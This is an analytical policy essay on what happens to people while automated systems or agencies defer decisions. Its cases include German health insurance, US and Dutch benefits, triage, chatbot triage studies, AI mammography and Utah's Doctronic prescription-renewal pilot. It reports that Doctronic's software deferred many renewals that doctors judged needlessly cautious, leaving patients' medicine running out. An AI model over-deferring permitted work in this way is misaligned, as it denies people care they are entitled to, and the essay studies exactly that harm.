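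Universität Bielefeld's case note *Antrag auf Krankenbehandlung* describes how the rule first reached the Federal Social Court (Bundessozialgericht). A patient's request for psychotherapy arrived on 16 December 2013. The insurer commissioned an expert opinion the next day without telling him, and refused the request on 27 January, a week after even the longer limit had passed. He paid for 24 sessions himself and asked for the money back. The insurer argued that it owed him nothing because he didn't need the treatment. In March 2016 the court ruled for the patient. It also held that someone with a deemed approval could ask the insurer to provide the treatment, instead of paying for it first and claiming the cost back.

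The court withdrew much of this on 26 May 2020, in the case of a man who wanted the drug Fampyra. According to the Bundessozialgericht's *Terminbericht Nr. 19/20* (2020), its press report on the day's rulings, a deemed approval now gives the patient only a provisional right to buy the treatment and claim the cost. The insurer can't refuse to reimburse him on the ground that the ordinary rules didn't cover the treatment, unless he knew this or was grossly negligent in not knowing. But the insurer must still decide the original request, and once a refusal becomes final, his right to buy at the insurer's expense ends. Three weeks later, the court's other health-insurance panel took the same view of the treatment itself (Bundessozialgericht, *B 3 KR 14/18 R*, 2020). In October the court added that a patient gets nothing if he had committed himself to buying the treatment before the deadline passed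 (Bundessozialgericht, *B 1 KR 3/20 R*, 2020).

The 2020 ruling leaves poorer patients with little, since they can't pay first and claim later. The judges replied that these patients keep their ordinary right to treatment, and that equality doesn't require insurers to give them treatment outside the ordinary rules. The Bavarian appeal court agreed in LSG München's *Krankenversicherung* (2021). That answer is fair for a patient whom the insurer would rightly have refused, but it doesn't help one who is entitled to the treatment, because she is still waiting for the insurer to recognise her ordinary right.

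A petitioner asked the Bundestag to restore the right to the treatment itself. Its committee refused in April 2022, arguing that all patients benefit when insurers work faster and that an insurer may have to settle a bill the patient owes but hasn't paid. A patient can leave a bill unpaid only if the doctor or supplier is willing to wait for the money.

### How often patients use it

The German health ministry's *Leistungsfälle und -tage 2023* (2025) records 355,587 missed deadlines in 2023 and 244 reimbursements, or about one for every 1,460 deadlines missed. According to IGES, a Berlin research institute that studied refusals by health insurers in 2017, the count of missed deadlines should include only cases in which the insurer gave no adequate reason for the delay. On paper, then, nearly all these patients had a deemed approval.

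Many patients had no reason to use the rule, because the insurer approved the request a little late. Six of the 18 insurers that answered this question for IGES gave that explanation, and eleven said that patients preferred to receive the treatment directly and usually wouldn't pay in advance. Patients also have to know about the rule. Of 1,000 insured people surveyed, 424 knew that a deadline existed, and 139 of those knew that a request could count as approved if the insurer missed it. Only 43 of the 139, or about 4% of everyone surveyed, said they would buy the treatment in any case. Others would do so only if it was urgent or fairly cheap.

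IGES recommended in 2017 that parliament establish in law a right to the treatment itself, so that people on low incomes could benefit too. Three years later the court ruled that there was no such right.

### Whether deadlines speed decisions or provoke refusals

The German statistics contain no evidence that the rule made insurers punctual. Insurers other than the AOK insurers, whose early data were faulty, reported 12,977 missed deadlines in 2015 and 244,914 in 2023. This nineteenfold rise is so large that better recording probably explains some of it. The number of requests may also have changed, and the 2020 ruling had reduced the consequences of missing a deadline. Without monthly figures on how long decisions take, nobody can separate these causes.

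When IGES asked 22 patient groups in 2017, eight had seen no change and seven had seen some. Of those seven, four reported faster decisions and three reported more refusals. Two groups mentioned other changes, particularly that the Medical Service now decided more often from the file alone. The insurers' answers are stronger evidence of hasty refusals because they are admissions. Some said that, because the law was unclear, they were increasingly refusing doubtful requests and advising patients to object. This relies on patients objecting, but a third of the people surveyed didn't know they could.

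In a Bavarian case published by Gesetze Bayern, an insurer argued that the time limits were so short that they risked premature refusals and pushed disputes into the objection stage. It claimed to have met its deadline of 16 August 2018 with a letter dated 9 August, but the court of first instance found that it had not decided until 4 September.

American drug regulation gives clearer evidence of how deadlines affect the quality of decisions. In 2008 Daniel Carpenter, Evan James Zucker and Jerry Avorn found that drugs the Food and Drug Administration approved just before its review deadlines were more likely to have safety problems later than drugs it approved at other times. The agency disputed their data. Its deadlines also carry no deemed approval, so the study concerns hurried approvals, not hurried refusals, but it suggests that officials review less carefully under time pressure.

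A weak rule may have little effect on either staffing or refusals, as a rough calculation shows. Suppose a treatment costs €3,000. If one missed deadline in 1,460 leads to reimbursement, each missed deadline costs the insurer about €2 on average, which is too little to justify hiring staff or rushing a refusal. Now suppose the insurer must supply every treatment it fails to decide on in time, and would rightly have refused one late request in ten. Each missed deadline then costs it €300 on average. It could hire more assessors, but it could also refuse every doubtful request on the last day and pay only for the objections. A stronger penalty for lateness therefore needs some check on refusals, such as a rule that a refusal without specific reasons doesn't count as meeting the deadline.

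### Tacit authorisation in the EU

The European Union's Services Directive of 2006 has a similar rule for businesses that need a permit. Article 13 requires authorities to set a time limit in advance and lets them extend it once if the case is complex. If they don't answer in time, the permit counts as granted. A member state may set a different rule if an overriding public interest justifies it, which can include the legitimate interests of third parties such as neighbours.

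Deemed approval suits permits better than benefits. A café owner whose permit is deemed approved can open the café, because the permit was the only thing missing. A patient whose wheelchair is deemed approved still needs someone to pay for it. For benefits, the agency would have to make a provisional payment automatically when the deadline passed.

### Paying before the decision

SSA makes such payments to some applicants for Supplemental Security Income, the disability benefit for people with little money. Staff in a local office can start *presumptive disability* payments for conditions on a short list, such as Down syndrome or the loss of a leg at the hip. State examiners can start them for any condition if the evidence already makes approval very likely. The applicant must first meet the other requirements, including the limits on income and assets. Payments last until SSA decides, for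 up to six months. At the 2026 federal rate of $994 a month, they total at most $5,964.

If SSA then finds that she isn't disabled, she keeps the money, so SSA bears the risk of its own medical guess. She may have to repay it if SSA refuses her for another reason, such as having too much in the bank. Disability Insurance, the benefit for people with a work record, has no equivalent payment.

The Dutch employee insurance agency, UWV, chooses whom to pay in almost the opposite way. Dutch employers generally have to keep paying a sick employee for two years, after which she can claim a disability benefit from UWV. The agency normally has eight weeks to decide, but it has too few doctors to assess everyone in time, so it pays an advance to people whose decision is late, whether or not their claims look likely to succeed. UWV's general policy in recent years has been not to reclaim the advance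 from people found to have no right to the benefit, although it can offset the money against another benefit for the same period, such as unemployment benefit.

This puts the cost of the shortage of doctors on public funds instead of on sick people. It is less risky than it sounds, because UWV knows who the applicants are and has two years of their employment and sickness records. But a long advance can end abruptly. Someone who has lived on it for a year and then learns that she is not disabled enough to qualify has lost a year in which she might have looked for work.

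If an agency does want an advance repaid, the way it collects the debt can undo the good the payment did. A person who fears the debt may refuse the advance, and one who accepts it may have a later benefit reduced when she can least afford it. In *Califano v. Yamasaki* (1979), the US Supreme Court held that people who ask SSA to waive an overpayment are entitled to an oral hearing before it starts deducting the money, much as *Goldberg* required a hearing before welfare benefits were cut off.

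### American unemployment insurance in the pandemic

The strongest evidence against paying first comes from 2020. When businesses closed, Congress created Pandemic Unemployment Assistance for self-employed people and others whom ordinary unemployment insurance didn't cover. States can check ordinary claims against wage records and with the former employer, but the new programme had neither check. Until the end of 2020, applicants largely certified their own eligibility, and they could claim for past weeks. Criminal groups applied in bulk with stolen identities.

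The Government Accountability Office estimated in 2023 that fraud across all unemployment programmes during the pandemic totalled between $100 billion and $135 billion, or 11 to 15 per cent of what they paid. The Labor Department's inspector general put improper payments of every kind, including honest mistakes, at $191 billion or more out of $888 billion. For Pandemic Unemployment Assistance alone, the department estimated that 35.9 per cent of the money was improper. States have recovered only a small part of it.

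California's Employment Development Department estimated in October 2021 that it had lost about $20 billion to fraud, roughly 11 per cent of its payments. Nearly all of that was in the new programme. The same department had a backlog of about 1.6 million claims in September 2020, so many genuine claimants were waiting while thieves got paid. A review team led by Yolanda Richardson and Jennifer Pahlka found that staff who checked identities by hand caught very little fraud. A thief with a complete stolen identity could pass the automatic check by giving the name and number on file, while a real claimant who had recently married might fail it. Approve-only automation is vulnerable to this kind of attack because it approves false records that match and sends incomplete ones to people for review.

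The response hurt genuine claimants too. Around the end of 2020, California stopped payment on 1.1 million claims that a contractor's software had flagged. About 600,000 of them later proved legitimate, according to the state's Legislative Analyst's Office. Bank of America, which issued the state's benefit cards, froze accounts that an automated filter had flagged for suspected fraud. In 2022 federal regulators fined the bank $225 million, finding that it had frozen accounts on weak evidence and made it hard for people to get their money back.

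The freeze is easier to defend than those figures suggest. If the other 500,000 claims were all fraudulent, the break-even calculation favours stopping payment as long as delaying a dollar to a genuine claimant did less than 83 cents' worth of harm. But some of those claims probably came from real people who never managed to prove their identity, which would lower that limit. Many who did prove it waited weeks or months, which raises the harm of each delayed dollar.

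### The break-even fraud rate

Rearranging the same calculation gives the highest fraud rate, *f*, at which an agency should still pay at once. With *c* again as the harm from delaying a dollar, and *R* as the share of wrongly paid money that the agency recovers, paying at once does less harm than making everyone wait for a full investigation if

*f* < *c* / (*c* + 1 − *R*).

If a delayed dollar does 25 cents of harm, the limit is 20 per cent when the agency recovers nothing and 33 per cent when it recovers half. The estimated fraud rate of 11 to 15 per cent across the pandemic programmes was below the 20 per cent limit, which justified paying at once, though the limit would have been lower if a delay did less harm. Pandemic Unemployment Assistance was well over 20 per cent if most of its improper payments were fraud.

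An agency can also do a quick identity check before it pays. Suppose 1,000 genuine claimants are each due $300 a week. A full investigation takes ten weeks and stops all fraudulent claims, while a quick check takes one week, costs $20 a claim and stops nine in ten of them. The example leaves out the staff cost of a full investigation.

| Fraudulent claims | Fraud rate | Loss if the agency pays at once | Loss if it checks identity first | Loss if it pays nothing for ten weeks |
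|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 2% | $60,000 | $101,400 | $750,000 |
| 100 | 9% | $300,000 | $127,000 | $750,000 |
| 250 | 20% | $750,000 | $175,000 | $750,000 |
| 500 | 33% | $1,500,000 | $255,000 | $750,000 |

Paying at once is the best policy only while fewer than about 35 of the claims are fraudulent, a rate of 3.4 per cent. Above that rate, the agency should check identities first. Making everyone wait ten weeks is not the best policy in any of these rows. These figures assume that the check never fails a genuine claimant. If it wrongly delayed one in twenty of them by the full ten weeks, paying at once would remain the best policy up to a fraud rate of 4.6 per cent.

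The fraud rate also depends on the policy. An agency that sees 2 per cent fraud while it checks wage records can't assume the rate will stay there after it stops, since thieves look for programmes that pay claims without checking them. It would have to keep investigating a random sample of its payments and be ready to resume the wage checks within days.

Paying first is therefore defensible when the agency already knows who the applicant is, few claims are fraudulent, and the sums are small enough to recover or write off. SSA's presumptive payments and UWV's advances come close to meeting these conditions. Pandemic Unemployment Assistance didn't, because it paid people the agencies didn't already know, sometimes for more than a year, and the money could rarely be recovered.

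A time limit on provisional payments caps the loss if the agency has misjudged the fraud rate, but the payments fully protect genuine applicants only if the agency decides before the limit. SSA's presumptive payments stop after six months. In 2024, its first decisions on disability claims took more than seven months on average. Claims strong enough for a presumptive payment should move faster, but an applicant whose claim takes longer than six months loses the payments while still waiting for a decision.

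## Triage in medicine: when referring upward uses up scarce care

A benefits agency can pay someone provisionally while it decides her claim. A hospital can seldom do anything similar, because giving a doctor's time, a bed or a scanner to one patient takes it away from another. Medical staff therefore triage patients, sorting them by urgency. A nurse or triage software can refer an uncertain case upward, to a more senior doctor or a better-equipped hospital. This makes that patient safer but lengthens the wait for the people behind her.

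### Why trauma systems accept so many false alarms

*Under-triage* means rating a serious case as minor, and *over-triage* means rating a minor case as serious. Ambulance crews risk both when they choose between an ordinary hospital and a trauma centre, which keeps surgeons and operating theatres ready at all hours. The American College of Surgeons has long advised trauma systems to keep under-triage to 5 per cent or less, but accepts over-triage of 25 to 35 per cent.

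Suppose crews pick up 1,000 injured people, of whom 100 are severely hurt. To meet the under-triage target, they must take at least 95 of the 100 to a trauma centre. People calculate the over-triage rate in two ways. If it is a share of the 900 people without severe injuries, a limit of 35 per cent allows 315 needless trips. If it is a share of everyone who arrives at the trauma centre, the same limit allows only about 51. Researchers who study ambulance decisions generally use the first definition, while hospitals that audit how often they call out their full trauma team use the second.

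The two targets differ so much because failing to take a severely injured person to a trauma centre does far more harm than taking someone there needlessly. In 2006 Ellen MacKenzie and colleagues compared similar patients with serious injuries at American trauma centres and ordinary hospitals. Within a year, 10.4 per cent of the trauma-centre patients had died, against 13.8 per cent of the others, or 3.4 fewer deaths per 100 patients. In 2013 Craig Newgard and colleagues found that treating a person at a major trauma centre cost $5,590 more than treating a similar person at an ordinary hospital. If preventing a death is worth $10 million, taking a severely injured person to a trauma centre is worth $340,000, which would cover the extra cost of about 60 needless trips. On these figures a crew should choose the trauma centre for anyone with more than a 1.6 per cent chance of severe injury.

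In practice, crews are less cautious than that. In a 2011 study of more than 122,000 injured people in the western United States, Newgard and colleagues found under-triage of about 14 per cent and over-triage of about 31 per cent.

The calculation counts only the money spent on a needless trip, so it assumes that the trauma team has time to spare, which may not be true after a bombing. Eric Frykberg, an American trauma surgeon, compared ten terrorist bombings and found that the death rate among critically injured survivors rose almost in step with the rate of over-triage. Ten bombings is a small sample, and chaos may have separately increased both over-triage and deaths. The London bombings of July 2005 didn't fit the pattern. Crews gave priority to 55 people, only 20 of whom were critically injured, yet 17 of those 20 survived. Several large hospitals shared the casualties, which probably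 kept the other 35 patients from delaying anyone's surgery.

### What long waits do in emergency departments

Emergency departments can run out of room on an ordinary day. In 2022, Simon Jones, Chris Moulton and colleagues published a study of more than five million patients admitted to hospital through England's major emergency departments between April 2016 and March 2018. They linked hospital records to death records to count deaths within 30 days. For each length of wait, they compared this count with a statistical model's prediction of how many patients would have died anyway, given factors such as age, sex, deprivation and other illnesses.

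Deaths began to rise five hours after arrival and kept rising up to 12 hours, where reliable data ended. Among patients who waited six to eight hours for a ward bed, deaths were about 8 per cent higher than expected. The researchers estimated one extra death for every 82 patients delayed that long.

If longer waits cause the deaths associated with them, admitting one patient "to be safe" can kill another. Suppose a doctor keeps a patient in overnight as a precaution, and another patient therefore waits six to eight hours instead of four. The second patient's risk of dying rises by about 1.2 percentage points (1 in 82). The precaution saves lives overall only if it lowers the first patient's risk by more than that. It can't do that for many people admitted for observation, because their risk was already below 1.2 per cent.

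The study was observational, so it can't prove that waiting caused the higher death rate. The hospital records contained little about how ill people were when they arrived. Staff tend to admit the sickest patients quickly, which would make long waits look safer than they are, but frail patients with several problems often wait longest, which would do the opposite. The death rate didn't rise before five hours but increased steadily afterwards, which makes a real effect more likely. The Royal College of Emergency Medicine has used the study's results to estimate that waits of 12 hours or more were associated with over 16,000 deaths in England in 2024. That estimate is less certain, because it applies the results to waits longer than any the researchers could measure.

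Many cautious referrals never take up a ward bed, and these do much less harm than those that do. In a 2007 study of emergency departments in Ontario, Michael Schull and colleagues found that every ten extra minor cases in an eight-hour period lengthened the average stay of sicker patients by 5.4 minutes. With 60 sicker patients in that period, the total delay is 324 minutes, or about half an hour for each minor case. A needless admission can occupy a bed for a day or more. The harm from over-triage therefore depends on which resource is short, and in English hospitals that is often ward beds. A tool that gets people admitted unnecessarily is far more dangerous to others than one that wastefully sends people with sore throats to an emergency department.

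### Chatbots that advise people where to go

Some of these referrals now begin with a chatbot. *ChatGPT Health performance in a structured test of triage recommendations* (Ramaswamy, Tyagi and colleagues, 2026) tested the consumer health tool that OpenAI launched in January 2026. Clinicians wrote 60 short cases from 21 areas of medicine. The researchers presented each case in 16 versions, changing details such as the patient's race or whether a relative played down the symptoms, and collected 960 answers. *Artificial Intelligence Health Tools for the General Public Fall Short*, from the American Academy of Family Physicians, reports that three physicians independently rated each case as non-urgent, semi-urgent, urgent or an emergency.

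ChatGPT Health under-triaged 52 per cent of the emergencies and over-triaged 65 per cent of the non-urgent cases, but did better with the cases in between. Under-triage includes advice to get care too late. For diabetic ketoacidosis, a complication of diabetes that can kill within a day or so, the chatbot sometimes advised seeing a doctor in 24 to 48 hours. Over-triage includes any advice to get care sooner than necessary, so the 65 per cent is not the share of non-urgent cases that the chatbot sent to hospital.

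If 1,000 people consult such a tool, 20 with an emergency and 600 with nothing urgent, these rates mean that about ten of the 20 don't go straight to hospital and 390 of the 600 seek care sooner than they need to. A designer can usually reduce one kind of mistake by accepting more of the other, as trauma systems do, but that doesn't work for a tool that makes both so often. If OpenAI made the tool more cautious, it would catch more emergencies but send even more minor cases to doctors. To reduce both kinds of mistake, the tool has to get better at telling emergencies from minor cases.

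The 960 answers are weaker evidence than they appear, because they come from only 60 cases, and only some of those were emergencies. ChatGPT Health reliably recognised textbook emergencies such as strokes, so the figure would have been lower than 52 per cent if the set had included more strokes. In the published peer review file, one reviewer called the design rigorous but suggested that the model did worst at the extremes because of the mix of cases in its training data. OpenAI has since released newer models, but nobody appears to have published a repeat of the test on them.

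A written case also gives the chatbot all the relevant facts, which a frightened person at home may leave out. In a randomised study published in *Nature Medicine* in 2026, Andrew Bean and colleagues gave about 1,300 British adults a medical scenario written by doctors and asked what the problem might be and where to seek help. Some participants used one of three language models (GPT-4o, Llama 3 or Command R+), while a control group used any source they liked. Given the scenarios directly, the models chose the right level of care 56 per cent of the time on average. People using the same models chose it less than 45 per cent of the time, no better than the control group. All three models date from 2024, so a current model might do better, but it would still depend on what the user thinks to mention.

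The control group matters because most people's alternative to a chatbot is their own judgement. Marvin Kopka and colleagues reviewed 19 studies in 2025 and found that language models chose the right level of care in 58 to 76 per cent of cases, and laypeople in 47 to 62 per cent. The models did slightly better, but the studies used different cases, and Bean's results suggest that much of the advantage disappears when people use the models themselves. Ranji, in *Insights from CODEX Director Sumant Ranji, MD, SFHM*, argues that the decisive test is triage of real patients, where human clinicians still do better.

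### Breast screening with one reader or two

A Swedish breast-screening trial tested a way of using AI software in which the software never has to abstain. Many European programmes have two radiologists read every mammogram separately, which takes a lot of specialist time even though the great majority of scans are normal. The trial randomly assigned about 106,000 women to this double reading or to AI-supported reading. In the AI group, software gave each scan a risk score from 1 to 10. One radiologist read the scans that scored 1 to 9, and two read those that scored 10. The radiologists could see the score, and they decided which women to call back for more tests.

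Gommers and colleagues published the final results in *The Lancet* in January 2026. The two groups were almost the same size:

| Outcome | AI-supported reading | Two radiologists without AI |
|---|---|---|
| Cancers found at screening | 338 | 262 |
| Interval cancers (diagnosed between screenings) | 82 | 93 |
| Share of all these cancers found at screening | 80.5% | 73.8% |

Interim results showed 44 per cent fewer readings in the AI group. That implies about 1.12 readings per scan instead of two, so roughly one scan in eight got a second reader.

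Interval cancers, the best measure of what screening missed, were 12 per cent less common in the AI group. The difference was not statistically significant, and the data are compatible with anything from about a third fewer to nearly a fifth more. The trial was designed to show that the new method was not appreciably worse, and it did. The share of cancers found at screening rose from 73.8 to 80.5 per cent, but that rise is less impressive than it looks because AI-supported reading found 76 more cancers and prevented at most 11 interval cancers. Even if interval cancers had stayed at 93, finding 338 cancers at screening would have raised the share to 78.4 per cent. Some of the additional cancers may have grown too slowly ever to harm the woman, and it will take longer follow-up to find out how many.

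The design has a clear advantage over deferral in how it uses scarce specialists. The software doesn't have to identify which scans it can't assess reliably, because a radiologist reads every scan anyway. If it gives a dangerous scan a score of 3, one radiologist still reads it instead of two. An uncertain score doesn't put anyone in an extra queue. The method does require a service where some scans would otherwise be read twice. A clinic with only one overworked radiologist could use the score to decide which scans to read first, but it couldn't save 44 per cent of the work this way.

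CoDoC, an earlier system from Google DeepMind, does use deferral. Krishnamurthy Dvijotham, Jim Winkens and colleagues described it in *Nature Medicine* in 2023. CoDoC works alongside an existing diagnostic model, without retraining that model or looking at the scan. It learns from past cases at which confidence scores the model tends to be more accurate than clinicians, and at which it tends to be less accurate. For each new scan, it either accepts the model's answer or defers to a clinician. On a large set of British mammograms, CoDoC produced 25 per cent fewer false alarms than double reading, with no more missed cancers, and reduced clinicians' work by 66 per cent.

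CoDoC saves more work than the Swedish method because no clinician reads the scans it doesn't defer. This also makes it riskier, since no other reader can catch a cancer that the model confidently misses. The results came from replaying old cases. Like the earlier methods of learning to defer, CoDoC doesn't account for how many scans are already waiting for a clinician.

### Utah's automated prescription renewals

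Utah's Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, which can suspend some state rules so that companies can try out AI, has let a company called Doctronic use software to renew prescriptions for about 190 common drugs, including treatments for high blood pressure, diabetes and depression. In uncertain cases, the software refers the patient to a doctor, and the patient's supply of medicine runs down in the meantime. Because the patient is already taking the drug, a delay can interrupt treatment, whereas advance approval, as in Medicare's trial, mostly delays treatment that hasn't begun.

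The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Draft Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, Doctronic, LLC* (2026) sets out the terms. The parties signed it in October 2025 for 12 months, with one possible extension. A patient proves her identity and uploads a photo of her pill bottle. The software checks a national database for a more recent prescription, then asks about side effects, allergies, other medicines and changes in her health. If everything fits the guidelines, it approves a renewal for 30, 60 or 90 days. It can't change a dose, start a new drug or renew a controlled substance such as an opioid.

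If the case is complex, the information conflicts or the patient's health has changed in a worrying way, the software defers to a doctor licensed in Utah. The patient or the pharmacist can also ask for a doctor. But if the software can't match the name on the bottle to the patient, it abstains without deferring to a doctor. It tells the patient it can't help and gives her an email address for technical support. A woman who has changed her surname since her last prescription could be turned away like this, with no doctor looking at her request.

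The agreement has three phases. In the first, doctors check every renewal for the first 250 patients before it goes to the pharmacy. In the second, they check every decision for the next 1,000 patients after it is made. In the third, they check 5 to 10 per cent of renewals each month. Doctronic's plans may have changed, since Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic’s AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah* reported that the company would check only a 10 per cent sample in the second phase.

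### What the first five months showed

Fierce Healthcare also reported results for the first five months, during which the pilot was still in its first phase. The software recommended renewal in 72 per cent of cases and deferred the other 28 per cent. The reviewing doctor agreed with 91 per cent of the recommended renewals. In the rest, the doctor wanted more information, such as a laboratory result, and a second doctor then looked at the case. At least one of the two accepted the renewal in 97 per cent of cases. Doctors thought that 31 per cent of the deferrals were too cautious. Out of every 100 requests, that gives:

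| What the software did | What doctors thought | Requests |
|---|---|---|
| Recommended renewal | The first doctor agreed | 66 |
| Recommended renewal | Only the second doctor agreed | 4 |
| Recommended renewal | Neither doctor agreed | 2 |
| Deferred to a doctor | The deferral was right | 19 |
| Deferred to a doctor | The deferral was too cautious | 9 |

About 21 of the 100 requests needed a doctor's attention, and the software would have let two of them through, which in trauma care would be called an under-triage rate of about 10 per cent. The rate is about 25 per cent if only the first doctor's opinion counts. Both rates are well above the surgeons' 5 per cent, though a missing blood test is usually far less serious than a ruptured spleen. The 97 per cent agreement rate is also biased in the software's favour, because Doctronic asked for a second opinion only when the first doctor objected,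 which could raise the rate but never lower it.

The company's own doctors made all these judgements, on a small number of cases. *Utah's Experiment With AI-Driven Prescription Renewals* (2026) criticised the thin evidence behind the launch and the lack of a planned independent evaluation. The state has since started one. According to its slides for the medical board, *Healthcare AI*, doctors agreed with the software as often as they agreed with each other. This agreement is reassuring only if the doctors were careful, and some may have approved routine renewals with little thought, as happens in many GP surgeries.

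The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement* page stated that neither the company nor the public had reported a serious safety incident in about the first three months. Where doctors and the software disagreed, Doctronic rated the risk as minor to moderate at most. Outside testers who tried to trick the system found weaknesses, which the office thought unlikely to harm ordinary users. These results don't show that the software would be safe on its own, because a doctor had to authorise each renewal.

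The Utah Medical Licensing Board (2026) nevertheless objected in an April letter that it had learned of the pilot only after the state had agreed to it. Eleven of the board's 14 members signed the letter, asking the state to suspend the programme. The state refused, mainly because doctors were checking every renewal (Utah Department of Commerce, *DOPL and OAIP Response to Board Concerns*, 2026). The American College of Physicians (ACP) objected that a refill request can be a doctor's chance to notice that a patient is getting worse, and that automation may remove that chance even when the renewal is correct. This objection will still apply after the first phase ends.

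### The patient's medicine in the meantime

In its summary of the results, quoted by Human Progress, the state described the needless deferrals as overcaution that is "appropriate and welcome" in a new system, and said that reducing it would improve access in the long run. The state also said that patients whose renewals the software did not recommend were offered a telehealth appointment.

Nobody has published how long those patients waited for the appointment or for a decision. The agreement sets no deadline for the doctor's reply, and it makes the time from request to pharmacy a performance measure only in the third phase. Without knowing how long patients waited, the state can't know whether the nine needless deferrals in every 100 requests were harmless. If the doctor takes five days, a patient with two weeks of tablets left misses no doses, but one with two days left goes three days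 without. Waiting does no harm until the tablets run out, but the harm may then rise steeply.

The harm from interrupting treatment also depends on the drug. Missing a few days of a hay fever tablet is unpleasant, but the labels of apixaban and rivaroxaban, which prevent blood clots, carry a prominent warning that stopping early raises the risk of clots and strokes. Both drugs were on Doctronic's list, and Utah proposed stricter rules for them in its Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Policy Memorandum* (2026). Before each renewal, the software would ask about bleeding, recent operations and other medicines, and would refer the case to a doctor if any answer was worrying. Patients would also need current laboratory results on file before getting the drug, and a doctor's visit after about 90 days.

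These precautions are reasonable for drugs that can cause fatal bleeding, but they will lead to more deferrals for the patients whom a gap in treatment would harm most. The same memorandum cites an estimate that 22 per cent of adults in Utah have no regular primary care provider. Such a patient might apply with no recent blood test and no doctor to order one. The memorandum uses that figure to argue against requiring access to full medical records, yet the proposed laboratory requirement could exclude some of the same people.

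Utah already has a partial remedy outside the pilot. Under a general rule that the memorandum describes, a pharmacist may supply an emergency refill without the prescriber's authorisation, for 30 days or the quantity last dispensed. The patient must already be taking the drug, the pharmacy must have it on file, and it can't be a controlled substance. Many of Doctronic's patients should qualify. But the agreement doesn't connect the pilot to this rule, so a deferred patient who runs out has to know about the rule or have a pharmacist who thinks of it.

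Automatically giving every deferred patient an emergency refill would be a mistake. If the software deferred because a laboratory result was out of date, another month of the same tablets is probably safer than none. If it deferred because a patient on apixaban reported blood in her stool, continuing the drug could cause a fatal bleed and stopping it could cause a stroke. She needs a doctor within hours, and no default is safe for her in the meantime. Overcautious deferrals lengthen the queue and make it harder for a doctor to reach her in time.

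That queue will matter more as the programme grows. At 10,000 requests a month, a deferral rate of 28 per cent would send doctors 2,800 cases, about 870 of them needlessly. Checking 5 to 10 per cent of the 7,200 renewals would add only 360 to 720 cases. Adam Oskowitz, one of Doctronic's founders, told Fierce Healthcare that the company could tune the system to approve more. Approving more would free doctors' time, but it would probably let through more requests that need a doctor, at the stage when the agreement removes the check before each renewal.

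The state's office had no robust evidence of benefit when it reported on the first three months. Supporters often cite an estimate that 125,000 Americans die each year because they don't take their medicines as prescribed. That figure includes people who forget, can't pay or dislike the side effects, so faster renewals could prevent only some of those deaths.

Utah has since approved more pilots. ASCO AI in Oncology's *Utah Pilot Tests AI-Issued Initial Prescriptions* (2026) describes one from Nolla Health, in which software prescribes acne creams to new patients. Doctors approve the first 100 patients' prescriptions in advance. People with mild acne can usually wait a week without much harm, so that pilot will provide little evidence about the harm caused by delay. Another company, August AI, has approval for routine refills but had not started by early October. Its pilot could provide the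 data missing from Doctronic's results if the state recorded how long each deferred patient waited and whether their medicine ran out first.

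## How to write an abstention policy

An abstention policy sets out when a system may decline to decide and what happens to the person affected until someone makes the decision. Several organisations in this table had planned for the system to abstain, but worked out what would happen to people in the meantime only after something went wrong.

| Case | Default state | Who bears the harm | Can it be undone? | What limited review | What changed |
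|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waymo, San Francisco blackout | Car stays stopped in the road | Other road users, patients, fire crews | Not a delayed ambulance | Number of remote staff | Fewer requests for help in a blackout |
| HMRC, Child Benefit | Payment stopped | Eligible families | Mostly, through arrears | Inexperienced staff, long forms | A month's notice before payment stops |
| Medicaid renewals | Coverage ends if nobody replies | Eligible people who miss the letter | Some bills, but not missed treatment | Gaps in the state's data | More automatic renewal, an optional trial period |
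| American disability claims | Application pending, no payment | Applicants | Benefits yes, lost work often not | Examiners and judges | Likely approvals go first |
| Medicare advance approval | Treatment waits | Patients | Not the weeks of pain | Contractors' reviews and letters | CMS complained to contractors |
| Australian job-seeker penalties | Payment cancelled | Job seekers | Partly, years later | No step for an official's discretion | Many penalties paused until officials decide them |
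| German health insurance | Request pending, then deemed approved | Patients who can't pay first | Partly | Insurers' assessors | A court weakened the rule in 2020 |
| Pandemic unemployment aid | Payment before checks | Public funds, then claimants with frozen payments | Little of the stolen money | Identity checks by hand | California stopped flagged claims |
| Utah prescription renewals | Patient's tablets run down | Patients | Depends on the drug | Doctors' time | Stricter rules proposed for blood thinners |

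In several of these cases, including HMRC's and Waymo's, the organisation chose its default when the numbers were small and did not revisit it as the numbers grew. Most of the organisations did not record how long people waited, so they had no early warning that the default had become harmful.

The cases differ most in whether the person was already receiving the service. An agency can protect a recipient by continuing to pay her. It has checked her once and knows where to send the money, and if she turns out to be ineligible, it loses one more payment for each week it takes to find out. To protect an applicant, it must start paying someone it may know little about, and thieves exploited this in the pandemic.

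But the same officials often handle both recipients and applicants. On the housing benefit figures, an unpaid applicant with a 70 per cent chance of being eligible suffers an expected harm of 10.5 each week she waits. A recipient who is still being paid and has a 60 per cent chance of being eligible costs the agency an expected 2.4 a week in overpayment. Officials who take files strictly in order of arrival ignore this fourfold difference.

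### What the policy should contain

The policy should begin by listing every kind of decision the system can decline to make and the default state for each. New claims, renewals and fraud alerts may all go through the same software, but "hold for review" can mean that payments continue for one and not for another. The policy should then estimate how bad a wrong approval, a wrong refusal and a week's wait in each default state would be, and how much an official's time costs. Without these estimates, nobody can tell whether a threshold for abstaining is cautious or reckless.

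The deferral threshold should fall as the backlog grows, because a fixed threshold keeps sending cases to officials who can't get to them. Saketos and colleagues' formula recalculates the threshold for every case. A written policy can instead use two or three threshold levels, depending on the backlog, which staff and claimants can understand.

A cap on deferrals guards against a wrong threshold. *Statistical and Structural Approaches to Algorithmic Fairness* (2026) describes the formal version, *bounded abstention*, in which the user sets the fraction of cases the system must decide and the system minimizes errors within that limit. The agency should base that fraction on its review capacity. If only two officials can read medical evidence, cases that depend on it need their own cap. The policy must also specify what happens to cases above the cap, since software that has to decide them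 could otherwise start refusing people.

Under queueing theory's *cμ* rule, waiting cases are ranked by weekly holding cost divided by review time, and the highest is reviewed first. The applicant above goes before the recipient unless her case takes more than about four times as long to review. The rule could leave a case with a low holding cost waiting indefinitely, so the policy also needs a maximum wait.

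A time limit does little unless something happens when it expires. A recipient can be paid for a further period, and an applicant can receive a provisional payment if her identity is confirmed and fraud is below the break-even rate. As German insurers showed, a deadline can also provoke hasty refusals, so the policy should require specific reasons for each refusal. It also needs a separate rule for surges, because when one fault makes thousands of cases uncertain, a threshold based on the usual probabilities will be wrong.

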